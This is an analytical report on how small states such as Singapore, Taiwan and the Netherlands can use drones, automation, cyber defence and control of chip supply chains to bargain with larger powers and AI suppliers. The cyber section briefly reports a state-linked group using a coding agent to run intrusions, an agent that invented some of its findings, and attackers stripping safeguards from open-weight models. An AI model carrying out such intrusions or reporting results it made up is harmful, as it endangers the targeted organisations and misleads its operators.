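| Case (neighbour wins with 80% probability) | Neighbour's cost of war | Small state's cost of war | Small state keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side has cheap uncrewed weapons | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Only the small state has them | 40 | 30 | 25 |
| Both have them | 40 | 60 | 10 |

Population limits the size of an army, but drones and automated analysis need fewer people, so a small state could use them to increase an attacker's losses without finding more soldiers. It could then keep 25 instead of 10. The main objection is that the larger state can buy the same systems in larger numbers, which would return the small state to 10 and make any war far more destructive.

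### Smaller cohorts in Singapore

Singapore conscripts young men for two years and can then recall them as reservists. The defence minister told Parliament that the population is too small for a volunteer force of the size the country needs, and put the number of reservists at 250,000 (Chan, 2026, *Speech by Minister for Defence, Mr Chan Chun Sing*). The average number of new conscripts fell 9%, from 19,100 a year between 2016 and 2020 to 17,300 a year between 2021 and 2025 (Chan, 2026, *Written Reply by Minister for Defence Chan Chun Sing*).

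The ministry had expected a larger fall in manpower, of one-third by 2030, according to *SAF TO DO MORE WITH LESS MANPOWER; SET UP CYBER FORMATION* (Koh, 2019), an article in the armed forces' magazine. The steepest fall will probably come later. About 14,000 of the 27,500 babies born to residents in 2025 are boys, who will reach conscription age around 2043. The armed forces, police and civil defence together now take 21,300 conscripts a year, so the intake would shrink by a third even if all of those boys served. Immigrants' sons would make up some of the difference.

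Ng (2022), in *Written Reply by Minister for Defence Dr Ng Eng Hen*, said that the armed forces had treated manpower as a main criterion for buying equipment for some three decades. The clearest result is the navy's next class of warship, which will displace 8,000 tonnes and have a crew of fewer than 100, according to MINDEF's *Fact Sheet* (2025). By Koh's account, that is about half the crew a modern frigate needs. Two people can run the bridge instead of five, and one can monitor the engines and other ship systems instead of four. The ship will also launch uncrewed boats, aircraft and submarines, and the ministry expects one ship to do work that now takes several. Deliveries start in 2028.

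Automation also lets the armed forces take people they used to turn away. Remotely monitored watchtowers allow servicemen with medical conditions to guard camps, and the ministry is rewriting its medical categories around what each conscript can do. This may matter as much as the smaller crews, because the birth rate has already fixed the size of each cohort and the forces can now use more of it.

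Chan objects to the word "unmanned" and prefers "remotely piloted" because the machines still need people: "They need different types of manpower." In 2019 the navy's team for one type of surveillance drone had three career sailors and one conscript.

### How many people drone units need

Ukraine has tried to replace soldiers with machines on a larger scale than any other country. It is not a small state, but it has only about a quarter of Russia's population. In *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army, Molloy estimates that Ukraine used about 10,000 drones a month in 2024 and more than 200,000 a month in 2025, and that drones cause about 80% of battlefield casualties. Radio Svoboda, the Ukrainian service of an American-funded broadcaster, reported that Ukraine's separate drone branch has 2.5% of the army's personnel and gets credit for 35% of the targets hit.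 Kasapoglu, an analyst at the Hudson Institute in Washington, concludes that drones let formations with few soldiers achieve far more than their size would lead one to expect.

The weapons are cheap, too. United24 Media, an outlet backed by the Ukrainian state, estimates that each confirmed strike on a soldier costs about $882. The drone branch reported 10,581 such strikes in April 2026, which comes to about $9 million, much less than the price of one fighter aircraft. These numbers come from a branch that competes for money and recruits, so they are probably flattering.

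Operating a drone takes more people than one might expect. Watling (2024), in *Automation Does Not Lead to Leaner Land Forces*, describes a mission he joined in June 2022. The drone could fly itself, but eight people had to drive into no-man's land, set up an antenna and guard the site for several hours. Specialists further back surveyed radio interference and studied the images.

Watling also considers an infantry squad of 12 that receives a small drone and a robot armed with a machine gun. Two teams of four have to stay as they are, because the robot can't storm a trench, climb into a building or take prisoners. The robot shoots better than the third team's gunner, but one soldier must supervise it, another must fly the drone, and it is unwise to leave either of them alone on a battlefield. The squad becomes much deadlier but stays about the same size.

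| System | People it needs |
|---|---|
| Singapore's new warship | Fewer than 100, about half of a modern frigate's crew |
| Singapore's newer weapon-locating radar | 30% fewer than the previous type |
| Reconnaissance drone in Ukraine, 2022 | Eight in the field, plus specialists behind them |
| Large American Reaper drone on continuous patrol, 2010s | Up to 150, mostly to make sense of what it collected |

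Watling's claim covers only land forces, which is consistent with the table. Ships and radars already had large crews doing routine work that a computer can take over, while new machines on land mostly created new jobs. Singapore is an island, so it has more to gain at sea, although its army takes most of the conscripts. The Reaper is an encouraging case for AI in particular, since Watling notes that automated analysis has already reduced the number of people supporting each patrol.

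The next saving in personnel would come from letting one person direct several drones. RUSI's *One Operator, Many Platforms*, a guest commentary by Richard Drake, explains that today even the leanest units need one operator per drone, and most need more. With better software, an operator could assign areas to search and approve strikes while the drones handled their own routes. This would help a country short of people more than any other change under discussion, but it is still mainly a proposal.

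Drones also don't last long. In the first months of the war, Ukraine lost about 90% of those it used, and a small quadcopter survived about three flights. At that rate, a team flying ten missions a day would have gone through 100 a month. Drake cites an estimate that a drone also needs new software, sensors and radios every 6 to 12 weeks to keep up with the enemy's countermeasures. This is a problem for an army of reservists, because someone who trains once a year will have missed four to eight updates.

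Machines have not made up for Ukraine's shortage of infantry either. Livingstone (2026), in *‘We don’t have infantry’*, reported Ukrainian brigades at 50% to 60% of their intended strength and sectors where at most 12 fighters held 5 to 10 kilometres of front. Watling (2025), in *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, found that Russian soldiers slip through the gaps between Ukrainian positions in groups of two to five. Russian forces also hunt Ukrainian drone pilots, which forces the pilots to work farther from the front and reduces how far past it their drones can reach.

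### When the larger state has the same systems

Russia copied Ukraine's drone tactics, and Watling judges that this reduced Ukraine's advantage. Euromaidan Press reports that Russia launched 301,000 small attack drones in June 2026, while Ukraine's commander-in-chief claimed that Ukraine launched 50 percent more. United24 Media reports that Russia plans to have 165,500 people in its drone forces by the end of the year. That is nearly ten times the number of conscripts who enter Singapore's armed forces each year.

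Money and factories don't guarantee a supply of trained operators. Orlova (2026) reports in *Russia Struggles to Staff New Drone Force as Military Recruitment Falters* that many Russian students have refused to join the drone force because they fear a transfer to assault units. A small state that treats its specialists well may recruit them more easily than a large one that doesn't.

The same equipment also tends to help the defender more, because an attacker has to move and movement exposes it to drones. In the formula, *c*ₙ then rises by more than *c*ₛ, and the small state ends up between 10 and 25. United24 Media reports that Russian losses matched or exceeded recruitment for five months in a row. But Russia kept attacking, so heavy losses did not deter it once the war had begun.

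How much of this another country can reuse depends on its geography. Ukraine's drones cover a belt about 30 kilometres deep along the front. Singapore measures less than 30 kilometres from north to south, so a belt that deep would cover the whole country. Chan told Parliament that Singapore has no hinterland for early warning and nowhere to fall back to. It would have to stop an attacker at sea or in the air. Ukraine's record at sea is encouraging, since its sea drones forced Russia's Black Sea Fleet to disperse although Ukraine has almost no conventional navy.

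Taiwan, which a wide strait separates from China, should benefit most from that lesson. It is buying drones, but not as a substitute for soldiers, and in 2024 it lengthened conscription from four months to a year. In 2025 its defence ministry asked manufacturers for nearly 50,000 drones over two years, about as many as Ukraine used in a week that year. A budget the government has since proposed would buy more than 200,000, or about a month's supply at the same rate. An invasion of an island might be decided faster than a land war and so require fewer drones, but China makes most of the world's small drones and many of the parts used in other countries' models.

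Drones may not be the right thing to buy first. Justin Bronk, a researcher at RUSI, told Forces News that drones help expensive weapons reach their targets but can't replace those weapons, and that a Western force relying on drones would suit Russia, which has the best defences against them. Singapore's planned "high-low" mix of advanced weapons and cheap commercial systems fits his advice.

A weapon also improves a state's bargaining position only if the other side knows about it, so secret capabilities help in a war but do little to prevent one. Singapore shows off its warships, but Chan said the armed forces would not disclose everything they develop.

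### Cyber defence without the best models

Cyber attackers also need skilled people, and AI now does part of their work. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding agent against about 30 organisations. By Anthropic's estimate, the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and the operators had to check the results because the model made some of them up. Almost all the evidence for this case comes from Anthropic itself. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the shortage of skilled labour, which used to limit the number of attacks, is disappearing.

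Defenders can use the same AI abilities as attackers. In July 2025 a Google AI agent found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database, and its developers fixed it before attackers could exploit it. A small state with few security specialists should gain more from such tools than a large one.

Woodward and Rogoyski worry that a producer state can take the best tools away from defenders more easily than from attackers. An order like the one of June 2026 binds hospitals and ministries that use a model openly, but attackers can remove the safeguards from open-weight models or misuse ordinary commercial accounts, where a developer can hardly check nationality. The cut-off state then faces attackers who are better equipped than its own defenders. Running an open model on the state's own machines helps, but Woodward and Rogoyski call this "a floor, not parity". The tests of Kimi K3 support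 them, since that model trails most in cyber security.

Access was already uneven before the order. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) notes that Britain's AI Security Institute had tested Anthropic's Mythos and the European Union had been offered access, while most other governments and central banks had no access. OpenAI had also given the European Commission its cyber model.

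A state without access to Mythos still gets some of the benefit. When a company with access finds a flaw in a web browser, users in Singapore get the repaired version too. But nobody abroad will check the software that Singapore's agencies wrote for themselves, so lack of access probably does the most harm there.

Woodward and Rogoyski note that most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings, which limits this danger for now. The campaigns seen so far relied on outdated software, default passwords and services left open to the internet, and AI mainly lets attackers exploit these more often. A state with little money would therefore get more protection from fixing these weaknesses than from training a model. Much of the defensive work, including sorting alerts and deciding what to repair first, doesn't need a frontier model.

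Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that the best public AI model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated cyberattack as the best one 18 months earlier, at about £65 per attempt. The attacks were noisy and fairly easy to detect, which favours organisations that monitor their systems. Costa Rica, a country of about five million, declared a national emergency in 2022 after criminals locked government systems, well before AI could carry out such attacks.

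Small states have tried to solve the shortage of specialists by borrowing them from companies. After attackers overwhelmed the websites of Estonian banks, newspapers and ministries in 2007, Estonia built a volunteer cyber unit within its Defence League. Singapore is organising reservists who work in cyber security into teams for each critical sector, such as energy or banking. These schemes make good use of specialists but don't increase their number, so in a crisis that hits every sector at once, the state may call up a security engineer whose bank needs them too.

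### Foreign models in military use

A military that uses a foreign AI model accepts the supplier's rules about what the model may do. Gupta (2026), in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*, recounts how the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026, after the company tried to bar the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI took its place within hours. The Pentagon could punish one supplier and turn to another, but a small state's defence ministry has no comparable leverage over either company. Ukraine had a similar problem with a foreign supplier in 2022, when its sea drones lost their connection on the way to Russian warships because Elon Musk, whose company runs the Starlink satellite network, had decided not to activate service there.

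The supplier's government can also intervene. During the war with Iran in 2026, the satellite company Planet Labs withheld images of the region at the White House's request. Gupta worries most about less visible measures, such as slower answers or an older version of the model, which a government could order while the company denied it. A ministry could detect some of this by giving the model the same test every day, but perhaps not in time for a battle in which a fraction of a second matters.

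A third danger is that the buyer cannot inspect some design choices. France sold Rafale fighters to India but kept the source code of the radar and mission computer, so India needs French permission to fit its own weapons. A state that has an AI model's weights still cannot tell from them why the model mistakes a fishing boat for a patrol craft. Running an open-weight model on military computers removes the first two dangers but not this one. The best protection is extensive testing on local data, which requires the same scarce specialists.

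Data centres add a physical risk. Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centres in Bahrain and the Emirates in 2026, and Iran named 18 technology companies as military targets. Singapore hosts many of the same companies. Gupta recommends that providers keep military and civilian work in separate facilities, so that a hospital's records aren't stored in a building that an enemy has reason to attack.

The United States takes similar precautions against its own suppliers. In a June 2026 memorandum cited by Woodward and Rogoyski, the president told American security agencies to use models from diverse suppliers and keep operational control of their systems. Singapore has some means to do the same, because it has its own defence laboratories and arms industry, and Chan lists stockpiles and alternative suppliers among the ministry's rules for spending.

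Singapore already depends on the United States for weapons. Its air force flies American F-15s and F-16s and has ordered F-35s. If the United States stopped sending spare parts, the aircraft could keep flying for a while on existing stocks, but it could cut off access to an American-hosted AI model the same day. Automation that relies on such models would help Singapore refuse a neighbour's demands but make American demands harder to refuse.

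## What small states can trade, withhold or pool

To refuse an American demand, a small state needs to hold something the United States would miss. Leverage is the power to make another side give way by threatening to withhold such a thing. An asset gives leverage if it passes three tests:

- Need: the other side uses the asset and would suffer without it.
- Replacement: the other side cannot get a good substitute soon.
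- Cost: the other side would lose more from a cut-off than from giving way.

A supplier's threat to cut off a country can work only if the concession it demands would cost that country less than losing the supplier. If losing the supplier would cost the country 50, the supplier can win a concession that costs 30 but not one that costs 80.

In 2025 the Netherlands backed down in a dispute with China after China withheld exports of simple chips. On 30 September the Dutch government gave itself power to block decisions at Nexperia, a chipmaker in Nijmegen with a Chinese owner. Within days China stopped exports of the company's chips, most of which go to China for packaging. Each chip costs cents, but a car contains hundreds of them, and a carmaker needs months to approve a substitute. As European car plants began to run short, the Dutch government suspended its order, seven weeks after issuing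 it, because it valued keeping the plants running more than control over one company.

China lost only some packaging business, so its threat was easy to believe. A small state that withholds something from a large one usually gives up a much bigger share of its own income, and the large state knows this.

### Hubs and who commands them

*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, explains why so few places hold this kind of power. Networks such as payments, internet traffic and chip production grow unevenly because newcomers connect to whoever already has the most connections, so most of the traffic passes through a few hubs. A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it or shut somebody out. Farrell and Newman call these the panopticon effect and the chokepoint effect. To do either, the government also needs laws and officials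 able to make the company that runs the hub obey.

Hosting a hub does not by itself give a state control over it. SWIFT, the service that carries payment messages between banks, has its headquarters in Belgium. After the attacks of September 2001, the American government obtained SWIFT's records through its data centre in Virginia. In 2018 SWIFT suspended Iranian banks to comply with American sanctions that the European Union opposed. The United States could have punished SWIFT's directors and the banks that own it had SWIFT refused.

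A hosted AI model gives its home government the power to monitor use and cut off access, because the developer handles every request and can close any account. A small state that only buys access has neither power. How it can respond depends on what assets it has and whether the US government already has some control over them.

| Asset | Does the United States need it? | Time to replace it | Main weakness |
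|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch lithography machines | Yes, for all advanced chips | Probably a decade or more | American parts and law reach the exports |
| Taiwanese chip factories | Yes | Several years, and falling | Taiwan needs American protection |
| Singapore's chip and equipment plants | Partly | Two to three years | American companies own many of them |
| Singapore's port, finance and courts | They are useful | Months to a few years | Rivals nearby, and coercion would destroy trust |
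| Gulf capital | It is useful | Short while markets fund AI | Other investors |
| Gulf energy | Yes, while American grids are full | A few years | The sites need American chips |

### ASML and the limits of Dutch control

ASML passes the need and replacement tests more clearly than any other company in a small country. Intel, Samsung and TSMC all make their most advanced chips with its extreme ultraviolet machines, which took about two decades to develop. But the light source in these machines comes from ASML's subsidiary in San Diego, and the US government can also require licences for foreign goods that contain American parts or rely on American technology. If the Dutch government cut off Intel, the US government could stop the supply of light sources, and ASML could no longer build the machines for anyone.

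The Dutch government issues ASML's export licences, but its restrictions have mostly followed American ones. In 2019, after American lobbying, it let the licence for an extreme ultraviolet machine bound for China lapse. In September 2023 it began to require licences for the more advanced machines of the previous generation, which use deep ultraviolet light. A month later the United States claimed control over two older models that the Dutch rules left out. The Dutch government took over the licensing of those models in 2024, so ASML now applies to Dutch officials for them too.

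When the United States widened its rules on foreign-made chip equipment in December 2024, it exempted the Netherlands and Japan because they had similar controls of their own.

A bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, would make that exemption harder to keep. EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits* (2026) reports that allies would have 150 days to align their controls with American ones before facing American restrictions. ASML could no longer service machines it has already sold to Chinese customers, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion. *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) reports that the foreign trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". Supporters of the bill want to attach it to the annual defence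 bill, which Congress takes up in December.

Sjoerdsma is working with the European Commission, Germany and France to stop the bill, according to *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state paper Global Times that relays Reuters. If the bill passes, he will ask Washington not to enforce it and will consider countermeasures with the EU. He has not threatened to withhold machines from American customers.

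On paper, the Dutch case also passes the cost test. Losing ASML would set American chipmaking back by years, while dropping the bill would only leave China with older machines. But carrying out the threat could ruin ASML, and the Netherlands relies on the United States through NATO. The Dutch could also bear giving way. Quell reports that ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales this year, and that AI demand pushed third-quarter sales to a record €11.7 billion. American lawmakers can also work out that other customers would probably buy much of what China could not.

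### Taiwan's factories and Taiwan's protector

TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips, including Nvidia's, so American AI developers would run short within months if it stopped. Withholding chips would hurt the United States most, but the United States also arms Taiwan against China, so Taiwan would be weakening its own defence. Taiwanese politicians call American dependence on TSMC the "silicon shield" because it gives the United States a reason to protect Taiwan, but Taiwan can hardly use it to make demands.

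Washington is also trying to replace Taiwanese chips with chips made in the United States. TSMC has promised to invest $165 billion in Arizona. In September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick proposed that half the chips Americans use come from American factories, and Taiwan's chief negotiator refused. In January 2026, Taiwan agreed that its companies would invest $250 billion in the United States in return for lower tariffs. Each new plant in Arizona makes the United States slightly less dependent on Taiwan. To slow this, Taiwan's government lets TSMC make chips abroad only with processes at least one generation behind its newest.

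American law reaches TSMC, as it does ASML, because TSMC's factories use American equipment. In 2020 a new American rule made TSMC stop producing chips for Huawei, which had accounted for about 14% of TSMC's revenue.

Taiwan has more freedom to withhold chips from countries that do not protect it. In September 2025 it announced limits on chip exports to South Africa, which had ordered Taiwan's representative office to leave the capital. South Africa asked for talks, and Taiwan suspended the limits within days. Taiwan's demand was small, it had little trade to lose, and South Africa could not retaliate against TSMC.

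### What Singapore holds

Singapore makes 10% of the world's chips and 20% of its chip-making equipment, but its bargaining position is weaker than those shares suggest because foreign companies run most of the plants. Micron, an American company, makes memory chips there, and Applied Materials, also American, builds equipment. If Singapore halted their exports, it would hurt American industry for the two or three years it takes to build and test a new factory, but it would also end new investment in Singapore. The American government also has authority over the parent companies.

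The port is easier to replace. It handled 41 million standard containers in 2024, but most were in transit between other countries, and shipping lines can move that traffic elsewhere to escape pressure. In 2000 Maersk, one of the port's biggest customers, moved its hub across the strait to Tanjung Pelepas in Malaysia to save money, and the Taiwanese line Evergreen followed two years later.

Singapore is the third-largest centre for currency trading, with about 12% of world turnover in 2025. In a 2021 survey by Queen Mary University of London, companies ranked it level with London for arbitrating commercial disputes. These businesses depend on foreigners trusting that the government will not use finance or arbitration for politics. Singapore could freeze a rival's accounts once, but afterwards many clients would move their money to Hong Kong, Tokyo or Dubai. It can therefore use its finance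 and courts to its advantage, but gets little from threatening to withhold them.

Singapore's place in the chip trade also gives it information, a small-scale version of what Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. Its customs officers and banks can see much of who orders advanced servers and where the servers go, which American officials want to know. But the American government can also find out by requiring licences for chips bound for Singapore, as it did in November, or by making chip companies verify where their products are. Singapore's help makes American enforcement easier, so withholding it would annoy Washington more than harm it.

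### Gulf money and Gulf power

Gulf sovereign wealth funds manage several trillion dollars, and AI developers need outside money because they spend more than they earn. But money is the easiest thing a small state offers to replace while other investors, such as Singapore's GIC, want to buy in. A developer can also raise money from the public by listing its shares. Gulf funds would have more bargaining power if the market for AI shares fell.

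Some small states can trade energy, which is scarce. American data centres often wait years for a grid connection, while Abu Dhabi and Qatar can supply gigawatts sooner. This helped the Emirates to win American chips, but without those chips the power has limited use for AI. If the Emirates switched off a campus they partly own, they would idle their own investment and probably lose their export licences. The advantage also lasts only until the United States has built more power plants.

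Qatar produces about 30% of the world's helium, which chip factories use for cooling. The United States is also a large producer, so if Qatar cut off exports, Taiwanese and South Korean factories would be hit first, and American companies would be affected mainly through the chips they buy from them.

### Sites in return for access

Leicht proposes that states trade data-centre sites for guaranteed access to AI models. The trade is meant to give a state leverage it otherwise lacks, because the host could cut the power if the developer broke its word.

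The earlier figures for a newer Blackwell chip, about 2.4 kilowatts and $2.65 an hour, give a rough estimate of what a developer would lose if its power were cut. A 1-gigawatt site would hold about 417,000 of these chips, and cutting its power would cost the owner roughly $26.5 million a day. At 200 megawatts, the minimum in Singapore's current competition for data-centre capacity, the loss would be about $5.3 million a day. That would be noticeable to a developer, but small compared with the roughly $219 million a day that Anthropic was taking in by October.

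A host's bargaining position changes over time, a pattern the economist Raymond Vernon called the obsolescing bargain in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). A mining company can demand good terms before it digs, but it cannot move the mine afterwards, so the host can then raise the price. Data centres fit this pattern only partly. The building and the grid connection stay, but the chips make up most of the cost and lose much of their value within about five years. An operator that no longer trusts its host can send the next generation of chips elsewhere, so a country that used the threat once would probably lose its future as a host.

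The proposal's main weakness is that the developer makes the promise, but the American government is likely to break it. In June 2026 Anthropic wanted to keep selling and could not. Cutting the power to its servers would have punished the wrong party and might have stopped services that local hospitals were still using. An arbitration clause would not help much, since contracts usually excuse a company that obeys its government's order.

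A promise from Washington itself would be worth more, because breaking it would hurt the United States diplomatically. Hosts may have to give up some authority in return. In May 2026 the head of the Philippine agency developing an American-backed industrial zone said the United States had asked for American law to apply there and for diplomatic immunity for its staff. The Philippine government refused, and the American official in charge denied having sought immunity.

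The bargain is most credible where power is scarce, the site is large, and both governments have signed. Singapore has little land or power to offer, so it is better placed to broker such a deal for the region, with sites in Malaysia or Indonesia and access shared among the participating countries. That requires its neighbours to cooperate.

### Suppliers from both blocs

Another option is to buy AI from both the United States and China, so that neither can cut off everything. According to Leicht's *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World* (2025), how well this works depends on what the two powers want. If both mainly want to sell AI, a country with money can balance between them and pick the best offers. If both restrict their best systems for security reasons, the country has to choose a patron, and will get access only if it is hard to do without and can protect what it receives. Leicht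 thinks the hardest case is a mixture, in which the United States restricts its models while China sells or gives away slightly weaker ones. The situation in late 2026 looks most like this.

Extending the earlier example gives a rough estimate of the value of adding a supplier from a second bloc. In that example, a state with two American suppliers stood to lose 167.5 of its 187.5 to one order from Washington. If it could also use a Chinese service worth 150, it would lose only 37.5. If buying from China made an American cut-off more likely, the state would still be better off unless the cut-off became about four and a half times as likely.

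That calculation applies to models but not to hardware. A bank can keep a Chinese model on its own disks without telling anyone, and AI Singapore builds SEA-LION on both American and Chinese bases. Huawei, however, makes too few chips to replace Nvidia, and its servers are hard to hide, as Malaysia and G42 found when American pressure made them give up Huawei equipment. A small state can therefore credibly buy models, applications and ordinary electronics from both sides, but mostly not advanced chips.

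In 2020 Singapore's largest mobile operators chose Ericsson and Nokia for their national 5G networks, while a smaller one built a local network with Huawei. The government never announced a ban on Huawei, so Singapore kept the Chinese supplier in its market without relying on it.

### The threat to turn to China

Some strategists want American allies to go further. They argue that the United States needs its allies' help to stay ahead of China, so allies should ask for the same commercial terms American companies get and comparable access for their armed forces. If Washington refuses, they say, allies should be willing to side with China, because otherwise they have nothing to bargain with. These strategists made the argument with middle powers in mind.

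This threat is more credible the less a state would lose by carrying it out. Taiwan cannot make it. The Netherlands has the most to offer China, in machines and servicing, but it would lose American parts and strain its alliance. Singapore would risk its supply of advanced chips and the spare parts for its American fighter aircraft to get Chinese models that it can already download. The Emirates used the threat most effectively, since they already had Chinese suppliers and had no formal American alliance to lose.

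China would not be a safer supplier either. Nexperia's customers learned this, as did Singapore in 2016, when Hong Kong customs officers stopped nine of its army's vehicles returning from exercises in Taiwan and held them for two months.

Still, the threat limits what Washington can do. The more it withholds from an ally, the less that ally has to lose by leaving. A country already shut out of the best models, denied chips and facing tariffs might find a Chinese offer attractive, so American officials who want to keep it on their side have to stop short of that point. A small state can also carry out a small part of the threat, for instance by moving more government work to Chinese open models. It would lose less by doing this than by changing sides, so Washington has more reason to believe it will.

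### Buying and computing together

Joint purchasing is the simplest way for small states to pool their bargaining power. In the earlier example, a supplier with a hundred small customers loses less than 1% of its income when one of them leaves. If 20 of them negotiated together, the supplier would risk losing about 19%.

Caribbean islands already buy vaccines jointly through a fund that the Pan American Health Organization has run since the late 1970s. The fund now buys for more than 40 countries and territories, and has required manufacturers to give it their lowest price. A group of island states could buy a digital identity system or an AI service for clinics in the same way. Members would have to agree on a common contract and similar data rules, which is tedious but feasible. Joint purchasing would get them better prices and support, but it would not affect an export order from Washington.

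Some countries also pool computing power. Eleven European countries, including Estonia, Iceland, Switzerland and the Netherlands, jointly own part of LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland with about 12,000 AMD chips. The EU pays about half of the cost, and each country gets computing time in proportion to its contribution. This gives Estonia access to a machine it could not sensibly build alone. Estonia depends on Finland to keep LUMI running, but the two countries share EU law and an alliance. Singapore and Malaysia would need similar trust in each other before a Singaporean hospital relied on a shared computing centre in Johor.

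Leicht estimates that a frontier developer owned by American allies would cost about $500 billion over four years. If Japan, Germany, Britain, France, Canada, South Korea, the Netherlands and Singapore split this in proportion to GDP, each would pay about 0.55% of its GDP a year. Singapore would pay roughly $3 billion a year and, if votes were proportional to funding, would hold about 2.5% of them.

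The group could afford the project, but the project might not stay independent, because the developer would need huge numbers of American-designed chips and Washington could refuse the licences. The project makes most sense if countries that hold chokepoints join, because they could retaliate against a refusal. It also needs a rule about who may use the model. If the members published it, other countries would get it without paying. If they kept it to themselves, Singapore would depend on a group led by Tokyo, Berlin and Paris instead of on Washington, though it would have a vote in that group.

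### Why coalitions come apart

The most powerful coalition would consist of the countries the AI industry cannot do without: the Netherlands for lithography, Taiwan for fabrication, South Korea for memory chips and Japan for materials and equipment. American AI developers would run out of new chips within months if these countries stopped supplying them. No member could bear the consequences of doing this alone, but together they would easily pass the need and replacement tests.

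A large state can weaken a bargaining bloc by offering its members separate deals. Suppose five countries could win concessions worth 100 from Washington, 20 each, but only if all five hold out. Washington offers one of them 30 to settle alone. That country gains 10, the other four get nothing, and Washington saves 70. Every member knows this, so each has a reason to settle first. A penalty of more than 10 for leaving would hold the group together, but governments rarely agree to one.

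South-East Asian countries faced something similar in 2025, when the United States imposed tariffs on nearly everyone. In April the economic ministers of ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states, agreed not to retaliate, and leaders said that no member's separate deal should harm the others. Each country then negotiated for itself, and the rates ranged from 10% for Singapore to 40% for Laos and Myanmar. In its agreement, Malaysia promised to match certain American trade restrictions on third countries. A joint position would have been hard to reach, since Singapore already had the lowest rate and little to gain from bargaining alongside its neighbours.

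The EU comes closest to having a remedy. Its law against economic coercion, in force since December 2023, lets governments approve joint countermeasures by a qualified majority, so one member won over by a separate deal cannot block the rest. This is why Sjoerdsma went to Brussels. But each country still decides on its own export licences, and the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that the lack of a common chip policy reduces Europe's bargaining power despite ASML, and that a divided Europe suits American interests.

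Robert Keohane's "Lilliputians' Dilemmas" (1969), an essay on small states in the Cold War, classes states by how their leaders see their influence on the international system. Leaders of a middle power think it can matter in a small group or an alliance, while leaders of a small power think it can never matter alone or in a small group. The dilemma is that small powers can still change things through large organisations, but each has very little say in them, and a larger member may dominate. Singapore would have more influence over each decision in a tight coalition with the chokepoint holders than in a broad one, but those countries need Singapore less than it needs them.

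Peter Katzenstein's *Small States in World Markets* (1985) suggests that small states can also gain strength by adapting quickly. He studied seven small European countries, including the Netherlands and Switzerland, that could neither shut out foreign competition nor push its costs onto others. They kept their markets open, and governments, employers and unions bargained over how to compensate the people who lost out. Workers accepted rapid change because they expected help. This adaptability improves a state's outside option. A country that can quickly retrain people and reorganise firms recovers sooner from a cut-off, so threatening one is less effective.

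Singapore's government, employers and unions have set wage guidelines together since 1972. This resembles the cooperation Katzenstein described in small European states, although Singapore's unions are much closer to the ruling party than those he studied. Such cooperation happens within a single country, so it does not depend on coalition partners whom Washington could buy off. But it took the European countries decades to build, and while it reduces the damage from a cut-off, it gives them nothing to withhold.

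### The Forum of Small States and ASEAN

Singapore founded the Forum of Small States in 1992 with 15 other countries. It now has 108 members, which is 56% of the UN's membership and a majority in the General Assembly, where each country has one vote. Countries that want a seat on the Security Council or support for a resolution seek small states' votes. A single vote is easy to replace, so small states would have more leverage if they pooled theirs, but the Forum is informal and does not vote as a bloc. Its members include allies of both the United States and China.

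The *AI Playbook for Small States*, from September 2024, is similarly informal. It collects what small countries have learned about adopting AI with few staff, little money and limited data. Such advice helps a ministry avoid bad contracts, and the members can agree on it without giving anything up. The playbook does not commit them to buy together or to support each other if a supplier withdraws.

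ASEAN has about 680 million people and a combined economy larger than India's was a few years ago. If its members bargained together, developers could not ignore their market. But ASEAN decides by consensus, and its members compete for data centres and differ over China. Its 2024 guide on AI governance is voluntary. Singapore and the Philippines are the only members to have signed Pax Silica, the main American-led grouping on AI supply chains.

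### Pax Silica

Pax Silica began in December 2025, when the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed a declaration on secure supply chains for AI. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from a Washington think tank, counts 25 signatories by August 2026. The later ones include India, Qatar, the Emirates, the Philippines, Sweden, Finland, Norway, Germany, Italy, Greece, Portugal and Kazakhstan, as well as Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Panama and Paraguay in Latin America. The European Commission signed for the EU in June (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). The Netherlands, initially a non-signing partner, joined the same month, while its minister was lobbying Washington against the MATCH Act. Taiwan, Canada and Estonia have taken part as observers.

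The members of Pax Silica have promised each other very little. The text they signed, which Japan's foreign ministry published with the *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), states shared beliefs and intentions. The most important point for a small state is access to the whole range of AI technology, which the signatories "will endeavor to provide" to trusted partners. They also support cooperation in enforcing each country's rules on sensitive technology.

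On 15 November 2026 ten members, the seven founders plus India, Qatar and the Emirates, signed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration. It sets out common definitions of the technologies and infrastructure to protect, including ports and terminals, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). Five working groups will work on subjects including innovation policy, supply chains and security. The declaration creates no tariffs, trade bans or treaty obligations, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

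In March the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not confirm that the department had spent any of it. The department also offered up to $50 million for a system that would use AI to check cargo, starting in Panama, by combining shipping records and customs declarations. Its operators would see much of the trade in sensitive goods. If the system spread to other ports, Singapore's knowledge of who ships what would be less valuable to Washington.

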